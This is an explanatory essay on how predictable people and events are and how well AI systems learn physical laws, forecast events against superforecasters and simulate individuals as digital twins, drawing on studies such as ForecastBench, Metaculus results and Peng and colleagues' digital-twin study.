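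Averages are predictable for the same reason that gas pressure is. Suppose each of a million people has a 15% chance of having a child in the next three years. If these chances are independent, the expected number of new parents is 150,000 and the standard deviation is

√(1,000,000 × 0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 357,

or about 0.2% of the total. But people read the same news and live through the same recessions. If the outcomes of any two people have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation becomes about 100 times larger, or 35,700, which is nearly a quarter of the total. Adding more people doesn't reduce this percentage much further. Forecasts of human averages are therefore most reliable when people act separately, and can fail badly in a panic or a boom, when everyone responds to the same thing.

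Institutions and habits also make people easier to predict. Without knowing anything about the individuals, anyone can predict that British drivers will keep to the left tomorrow and that most employers will pay their staff at the end of the month. Laws, contracts and timetables exist partly so that people can rely on each other in this way. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) notes some larger-scale regularities too, such as the tendency of bigger cities to produce disproportionately more output and innovation, but says that nobody has found a unified theory connecting such patterns to the interactions of individuals.

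Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, is more pessimistic. He holds that social processes, unlike physical ones, follow no fixed laws, so calculations from social data predict correctly only if the future is exactly like the past. He cites crime-prediction software that in some cases was right less than 1% of the time. This is a fair criticism of the software, but the future doesn't have to be exactly like the past for predictions to work. An insurer can set sensible prices for next year even though different people will crash their cars, as long as the overall accident rate doesn't change too much.

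The economist Friedrich Hayek had taken a position between these extremes. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964) and his Nobel lecture ten years later, he argued that social scientists can often predict the general pattern of events but not the details. An economist can predict that a rent limit set well below what tenants would pay will cause a shortage of flats, but not who will fail to find one. Hayek thought the details depend on more particular facts than anyone could collect. In a passage that Hamilton and colleagues quote, he described the economic problem of society as how to use knowledge "which is not given to anyone in its totality". A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a farmer knows which field floods, and much of this knowledge is never written down.

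The experiments and surveys fit Hayek's view quite well, but that view gives forecasters less than they usually want. Hayek accepted that a theory predicting only patterns rules out fewer outcomes and is therefore harder to refute. Economists also can't rely on deriving the patterns from people's consistent preferences, because the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem allows total demand to rise with the price. Their belief that demand usually falls as the price rises comes from observing many markets.

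## Can an AI learn what it cannot derive?

Machine learning relies on observation instead of derivation, as economists do when they watch markets, but on a far larger scale. An engineer picks a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer adjusts them until the formula reproduces a set of known examples as closely as possible. The formula can then predict new cases, although nobody derived it.

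The pendulum is a simple example of the benefits and drawbacks of this. From Newton's laws, a physicist can derive that a gently swinging pendulum of length L takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to swing across and back, where g is the strength of gravity. Someone who had never heard of Newton could time fifty pendulums and find that T is about 2.01√L, with T in seconds and L in metres. This formula would predict the fifty-first pendulum just as well as the derived one. But if all fifty swung gently, it would be wrong about a pendulum released from the horizontal, which takes 18% longer. It would also fail on the Moon, where pendulums take about two and a half times as long. Both results can be derived from Newton's laws but not from the fifty measurements, in which neither the width of the swing nor the strength of gravity varied.

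### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the cell. Finding the shape by checking every possibility would take far too long. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes to compare. Simulating every atom is usually too slow as well, because it requires tiny time steps.

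In 2020 the company DeepMind entered a neural network, AlphaFold 2, in a competition to predict protein shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its typical error was about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century and deposited in a public database. It also used the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Positions that change together across species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

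The network contained very little physics. Its designers built in some geometry, such as the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape, and penalised predictions with impossible bond lengths. A conventional simulation separated overlapping atoms at the end, but this hardly affected the accuracy.

AlphaFold mostly fails where its data has gaps. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. It also tends to give a single shape for proteins that switch between several, because the database usually records only one. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested it on a protein that holds ATP, the cell's fuel, in a pocket. They replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place with ones that could not. This removed the chemical reason for the binding, but the altered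 protein resembled ones in the training data, and AlphaFold 3 still put the ATP in the pocket.

### Weather forecasts without the equations of motion

A conventional weather forecast comes from a supercomputer that solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid. A learned weather model replaces the equations with a neural network, trained on decades of data to predict the weather a few hours ahead. It forecasts further ahead by using its own output as the next starting point. Such a model can produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics chip, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*.

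These models still depend on physics, but mostly through their data. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines observations with a physics-based model that fills in what no instrument measured. Most learned models also need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can forecast. Wessel and colleagues say that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now emerging.

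The equations of motion still apply in record-breaking weather, but forecasters worried that learned models would fail there. Early evidence seemed to confirm this. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes a global study by Zhang and colleagues in which three leading AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records would be broken, and by how much.

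Both Wessel and Van Velthoven's teams think that study was unfair to the AI models, which had been trained to give a single forecast with the smallest squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 40 °C. A forecast f has an expected squared error of

½(f − 36)² + ½(f − 42)²,

which is smallest at f = 39. The best single forecast is therefore below the record even though the record has a 50% chance of falling. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that these single-forecast models usually carry more information about extremes than the physics-based one, once statisticians correct all the forecasts in the same way.

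Newer AI models produce a set of possible forecasts, as weather centres do with their physics-based models. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on heat over land in 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, the AI models' probabilities for record heat scored 21% and 24% better than those of the leading European physics-based system. Between 39% and 45% of the record temperatures were above all the physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI model. A routine statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts reduced these misses to about the AI model's level, but the corrected forecasts still had worse overall scores for extremes than the AI models.

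Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the thresholds beyond the old records. As the thresholds rose, the AI models' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. All the advantages narrowed as the forecast lead time increased from two days to ten.

A likely reason for the success with heat is that a local record may be ordinary weather elsewhere. London first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains many such days in Spain. In a 2025 experiment that supports this explanation, Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a model's training data, and the model could no longer forecast the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from examples in other oceans. With full training data, current models do well on such storms. *Can AI Forecast the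 Extremes?* (2026) tested three models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two in operational use outperformed the physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

### Do accurate predictions mean the law has been found?

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force towards the sun that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law explains tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force law.

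1. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets at regular intervals.
2. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999.
3. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own eight planets. If the network already predicted orbits by way of forces, a few examples should have been enough.
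4. They repeated this with the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems, then had a program search for a formula that summarised the network's answers.

The predicted forces were inaccurate, and the program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. One sample gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance.

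The examples did not cause the network's failure. When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple method the same examples along with the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in all five samples. The network may have had no way to learn a planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied.

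Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn only as much about the board as they need to choose legal moves. They trained networks on lists of moves until nearly every move the networks chose was legal, then trained them further to output the position of the pieces. The boards the networks produced often contained mistakes, but they usually allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones.

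Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got different results by changing the training. In *From Kepler to Newton*, they found that one cause of the failure was how Vafa and colleagues had represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors.

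They then varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step τ, Newton's laws give approximately

r(t + τ) = 2r(t) − r(t − τ) + aτ²,

where r is now the planet's position measured from the sun and a is its acceleration, which depends only on where the planet is. Two positions are therefore enough to calculate the next one. When the network could use only two, Liu and colleagues could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. With 100 positions, they could read the force less precisely, but the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. They called the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

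The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant rejecting the one that had found the force. Liu and colleagues chose the limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Every planet in their data orbited the same sun, so the network could learn nothing about mass.

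In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question whether the original network had failed. They repeated the experiment and argue that the extra training on forces damaged what the network had already learned. When they left the network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout to its internal activity, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces in unfamiliar systems. After the extra training, the correlation was 0.05. They traced much of the damage to the extra training data, in which every star had the same mass.

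This is good evidence that the network contained information about the force, but it doesn't show that the network used this information to predict orbits. A readout can often find several quantities in the same network, including some that play no part in its predictions. Vafa and colleagues had avoided such readouts for that reason.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins but added physics to the training. Training the network to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut the average squared error of its forecasts by more than 80%. Other changes helped it learn forces from a few examples, but only partly. On a scale where 1 means every force points in exactly the right direction, the best version scored 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. The version with the most accurate forecasts was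 not the one that kept angular momentum closest to constant.

So a network can learn something close to the force law, but its accurate predictions are poor evidence that it has. Whether it has learned the law doesn't matter for predicting where Mars will be next year, but it matters a great deal for planning something new, such as a rocket launch, because a rocket under power doesn't follow an ellipse.

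### Three frames of a falling apple

The orbit network may not have learned the law even from ten million examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would need almost none. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the leading one. He added that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

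titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, objected that far too many theories fit such frames. The apple might be falling because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, because the ground pulls on everything equally, or because objects simply speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against Newton, since they do not visibly move towards each other.

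Two apples do attract each other, but far too weakly for a webcam to detect. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, this would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

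A little arithmetic shows how little three frames contain. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in frames a time τ apart, its acceleration is

(y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/τ².

Three frames give only one value for the acceleration, so they can't show whether it changes as the apple falls. At 30 frames per second, the top of this fraction is about 11 millimetres, so errors of a millimetre in each height would make the answer uncertain by about 20%. According to Newton's theory, gravity weakens by about one part in three million for each metre of height. The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are even harder to detect near the Earth. Astronomers first saw them in the orbit of Mercury, which turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

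titotal also pointed out that the pictures of an apple and grass in the post were computer-generated, by software that included neither theory of gravity.

Several readers defended Yudkowsky. The best reply is that he had claimed only that the mind would consider general relativity, and people can consider a theory long before they have evidence for it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and a superintelligence might have explored all such mathematics before it saw an apple. Another reply was that general relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind that finds curved geometry easy. Probability theory makes clear what this would achieve:

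P(Einstein | frames) / P(Newton | frames) = [P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton)] × [P(Einstein) / P(Newton)].

Both theories predict practically the same frames, so the fraction in square brackets that compares those predictions is almost exactly 1. After three frames, the mind would still rank the two theories as it did before seeing any, by how simple or natural it found them.

Other readers argued that an image contains millions of bits, while the basic laws of physics would probably fit into a few thousand. But one commenter noted that the laws are only a small part of a theory that explains the pixels. The theory also has to describe a camera, a planet and an apple, and how light travels between them. These are bridge laws in Nagel's sense, and a mind that favours short explanations might choose the wrong physics because it was easier to connect to the image.

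Yudkowsky's sentence is defensible if "consideration" means having the theory on a very long list. But to act on the theory, a mind would need a reason to prefer it to the others. titotal is right that finding one requires suitable observations, and often an experiment that isolates one cause.

Current AI systems can do simple experiments of this kind, though not yet reliably. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put twelve language models in simulated rooms where one law of physics had been changed, for example so that two balls rose when they were close together. The models could push and throw objects and build instruments, but nobody told them to look for anything unusual. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other eleven models never did. When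 the researchers gave Astra a clue and told it that the laws might be different, it succeeded in 28.6% of attempts. When they stopped it from building instruments, it succeeded in 4.8%.

### What a machine could learn about people

If a machine can learn how bank runs unfold from records of earlier ones, nobody needs to derive them from physics. A language model also starts with far more than three frames of an apple. Its training text includes textbooks on general relativity, so it doesn't have to infer the theory. It also includes novels, court judgments, company reports, diaries and millions of online arguments, in which people describe what they did and why. Any large collection of American writing is enough to predict the last digit Pylyshyn's pedestrian dials, without any knowledge of neurons. Researchers already use such models to build digital twins, which are simulations of particular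 people.

This record is vast but much less systematic than the data behind the weather models. Forty-three years of ERA5, sampled every six hours, provide more than 60,000 snapshots of the whole atmosphere. Americans have held only 60 presidential elections, under changing rules and with different voters. Much of the local knowledge that Hayek described is never written down. And if nobody has ever tried a policy, the record contains no examples of its effects, just as measurements of fifty pendulums on Earth contain no examples of how a pendulum swings under different gravity.

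Language models also first learn to continue text, much as the Othello networks learned to make legal moves. That may require a detailed model of people, or only of how people write. Most depositors who hear a rumour about their bank neither act on it nor write about it, and newspapers are more likely to report on those who panic. A model trained on newspapers could therefore describe a bank run convincingly but misjudge how often rumours cause one.

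## How well do AI systems now predict people and events?

Researchers score forecasters over many questions because a single outcome, such as one bank failing, can't show whether a 10% chance was the right forecast. On these tests, the best AI systems now predict public events about as well as the best human forecasters, but they are still poor at predicting how a particular person will answer a new question.

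### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, the score is

(f − o)²,

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to another that doesn't scores 0.04 and 0.09, an average of 0.065. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

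If the true probability is p, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by giving their honest probability. No forecaster can reduce the second term, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a 98% chance. Two forecasters' raw scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions or someone has adjusted for how hard the questions were.

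### ForecastBench and its critics

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a test of forecasting called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions about future events. Epoch AI notes that models therefore can't have seen the answers in their training data. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

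The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference like the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute cautioned that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

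Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams have done better in experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

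Another objection is that, on market questions, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these probabilities, so it may have done little more than copy them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market probabilities provided. 442 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did clearly better after Dominus allowed for the few that would beat it by luck.

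Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench converts scores to a scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. On market questions, submitting the market price unchanged would have earned 70.9 points, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so this objection applies equally to them.

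A market price already combines the judgement of many people, and matching it is hard. But an AI that relied on prices would be less useful for questions that nobody had bet on. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 points when given the market price and 51.5 without it. Those models lacked the tools that the competing systems use, so a system with those tools would probably score higher than 51.5 without prices.

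Some anecdotal evidence suggests that AI can beat markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recounts meeting a company founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. An AI that merely copied market prices could not have done that. However, founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

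The forecasting site Metaculus runs a test that largely avoids both objections. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI bots in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 297 questions to 173 bots and 99 of those questions to the professionals. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the choice.

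Metaculus compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1 means the bots gave that outcome about 1% less probability than the Pros did, and −20 means about 18% less. The table combines Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the summer figures from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
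|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935) |

The Pros won in summer 2026 by only 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in about 94% of seasons. This doesn't prove they are equal, but the bots have clearly caught up a great deal since 2025. The interval for spring 2026 excludes a gap as large as the average gap in any earlier season.

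Four of the ten individual Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the bot team made it worse, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete as individuals in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. In spring 2026 a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. Winning one Cup takes some luck, so the team results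 are better evidence.

The best AI systems are roughly level with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. They are not yet far enough ahead to refute the 2025 prediction by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

### What the AI forecasters do

These systems mostly work by researching carefully and averaging forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. Metaculus's own bots receive a news summary and instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes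 a simpler entry by xAI, which gave a model search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) likewise concludes that combining several forecasts is "not optional".

A general-purpose model with a simple prompt forecasts well but not exceptionally. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one such bot came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. But many entrants answer only a few questions, and the bot also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

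### Digital twins of real people

Predictions about one person are harder to base on the news. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given a large amount of information about a real person in its prompt and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which later appeared in the journal *Science Advances*.

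1. They started with Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences.
2. They gave all of one person's answers, about 128,000 characters, to the model GPT-4.1 and asked it to answer as that person.
3. They invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. In total, 1,784 people took part.
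4. The twins answered the same questions, and the researchers compared each twin with its human.

They measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of six, so its accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins and humans for each outcome, to see whether the twins put people in the right order.

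| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 achieved by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers get 0.629. Hundreds of extra answers improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts by only 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The extra answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people. That is about as poor as most predictions in the Fragile Families research.

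Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same, as an example from the paper shows. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics answer 3 for both, while twins given the full data answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the answers based on the full data show which person feels less in control.

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors and found five distortions:

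- The twins were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than the humans' did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the real people.
- They relied on stereotypes. Twins with the full data answered much like twins that knew only demographic facts.
- They represented some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and religious attendance.
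- They had ideological biases. Compared with their humans, they put more trust in other people and were more willing to accept algorithms in hiring.
- They were too rational. They knew facts that their humans didn't, and they avoided some common errors of judgement.

Part of the first distortion may be unavoidable. When a model has little information about a person, its best single prediction is close to the average, so its predictions for a thousand people will vary less than the people do. Single-forecast weather models underestimate record heat for the same reason. To make the twins vary as much as real people, a researcher must accept less accurate predictions about each person.

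Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others, and the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 on a more predictable setting. They didn't test the leading models of late 2026, but a better model can't recover facts missing from its data.

Other researchers have reported much better results. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation 0.590. However, the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information. Data on how satisfied someone is with their income, for example, makes it easier to predict how they feel about their standard of living. Peng's team tested their twins on entirely new studies, so their result is more relevant to anyone who wants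 to know how people will react to something new. The German result is more relevant to a company that wants to fill gaps in a survey.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe twins that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. On questions from a standard social survey, these twins matched people's answers 83% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Twins built only from demographic facts reached 74%. Park's team also found much higher correlations than Peng's, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's correlations compare answers to different questions within one person. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting that a person likes holidays more than taxes, as nearly everyone does, so it is a much weaker test of whether the twin captures differences between people.

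### Predicting the results of experiments

Language models are better at predicting averages. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments, which measured 476 effects, such as how far a message changed people's opinions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The model did just as well on experiments that were unpublished when its training ended, so it can't have relied only on memory.

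Peng and colleagues note that models also tend to overestimate the size of such effects. A high correlation can hide this. If three messages really change support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect. A campaign could use the model to choose the best message, but not to decide whether any of them was worth the money.

Some successes may still come from memory. Peng's team tested the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with whatever option someone has preselected for them. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic textbook experiment but failed to reproduce the effect in a newly designed one. Using only famous experiments would have made the twins look far more human.

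Training on experimental data can improve a model's predictions. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe work by Akaash Kolluri and colleagues, who trained two small models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. On experiments outside the training data, the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of human answers 12 to 13% better than did that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model.

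### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) presented as a "foundation model of human cognition" and published in *Nature* the following year. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Given what a participant has seen and chosen so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' existing models did, and it worked on some new kinds of task.

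Critics doubt that predicting people's behaviour makes Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mental mechanism for the behaviour it predicts, and that it could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, even data that people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that doesn't think could give the same answers as one that does, so matching people's choices doesn't show that Centaur makes them the way people do.

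These criticisms are persuasive if the goal is to explain behaviour. The same problem arose with the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without clearly learning Newton's law. The criticisms matter less to someone who only wants to predict people's choices in situations that resemble the old experiments. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. Its knowledge of people may not transfer well, but they suggest that its older underlying language model or their question format could also be responsible.

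Binz and colleagues later built a larger collection, Psych-201, which Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe. The data showed that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it behave less like people. Companies train assistants to be accurate and considerate, which people often are not.

### The limits of simulated societies

If thousands of simulated people behaved like a real population, a planner could test a policy on them first. Simile, a company founded on Park's work, raised $100 million from investors in February 2026. But a simulated society has to get more right than a survey does, because its members react to each other.

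In Peng's study, the twins' average answer differed from the humans' by about a third of a standard deviation. The average answer of about ten randomly chosen people would be nearly as accurate. Adding more twins would hardly help, because they all run on the same model and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their shared errors don't average out.

The lack of variety may do even more harm. In Granovetter's crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. One person has each threshold from 0 to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If a simulation moved everyone's threshold halfway towards the average, the thresholds would run from about 25 to 74. The average would be the same, but the simulation would predict no riot because nobody would start.

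The other distortions could mislead a planner too. Twins that are unusually trusting and well informed might leave their money in a bank while real depositors queued to withdraw theirs. Some errors have nothing to do with people. Kinzinger and Hartmann report a test by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the first option listed 63% of the time. A planner who didn't vary the order of the options could easily mistake this bias for a public preference.

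### Why events are easier than individuals

Forecasters of public events can draw on a lot of existing work. Journalists report on an election every day, pollsters question voters, and historians have recorded how often governments in a similar position lost. An AI can read all of this in minutes and start from the *base rate*, the frequency of such outcomes in the past. But nobody publishes polls about whether a particular woman in Ohio will apply for a job. Her decision may depend on a conversation she had last week, which 500 older answers about her personality won't include.

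The two kinds of test also have different standards. An AI forecaster succeeds if it matches other forecasters, who may all be quite uncertain, while a digital twin has to match the person. Many of the forecasting questions are also easy, as Dominus found that in half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Peng and colleagues' study of digital twins doesn't show whether AI is worse than people at predicting individuals, because they didn't ask the participants' friends or coworkers to make the same predictions.

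The results for an anonymous survey panel may understate how well an AI could predict politicians and chief executives. Panel members leave much less material than a finance minister, who leaves decades of speeches, votes and interviews, and whose habits other people write about.

### Forecasts for choosing an action

Someone choosing between actions needs to know what would happen *if* they took each one. Researchers have tested these *conditional forecasts* much less than the unconditional forecasts usually used in tournaments. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that matches experts on ForecastBench but has handled only unconditional questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts around late 2025, and that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts he spoke to think AI is still behind the best superforecasters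 here and expect it to improve gradually. The institute is working on a better test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can lead to the wrong action. For example, a hypothetical central bank usually cuts interest rates when the economy is weak. In 100 typical years, the economy is weak in 30, and the bank cuts rates in 24 of those. It also cuts rates in 14 of the 70 strong years. The chance of high unemployment a year later is as follows.

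| State of the economy | If the bank cuts rates | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 80% |
| Strong | 5% | 10% |

Cutting rates helps in both cases. But most cuts happen in weak years, so high unemployment follows 40% of cuts and only 17% of decisions not to cut. A central banker who relied on these figures would never cut rates, even though a forecaster who gave them would get an excellent Brier score.

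The banker needs a *causal forecast*, which compares the two actions in the same circumstances. In this example, high unemployment would occur in 21.5% of years if the bank always cut rates and in 31% if it never did. Alexander suggests that an AI could produce such forecasts by making many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no facts about the economy have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the AI leaves out a fact that influenced both the decision and the result.

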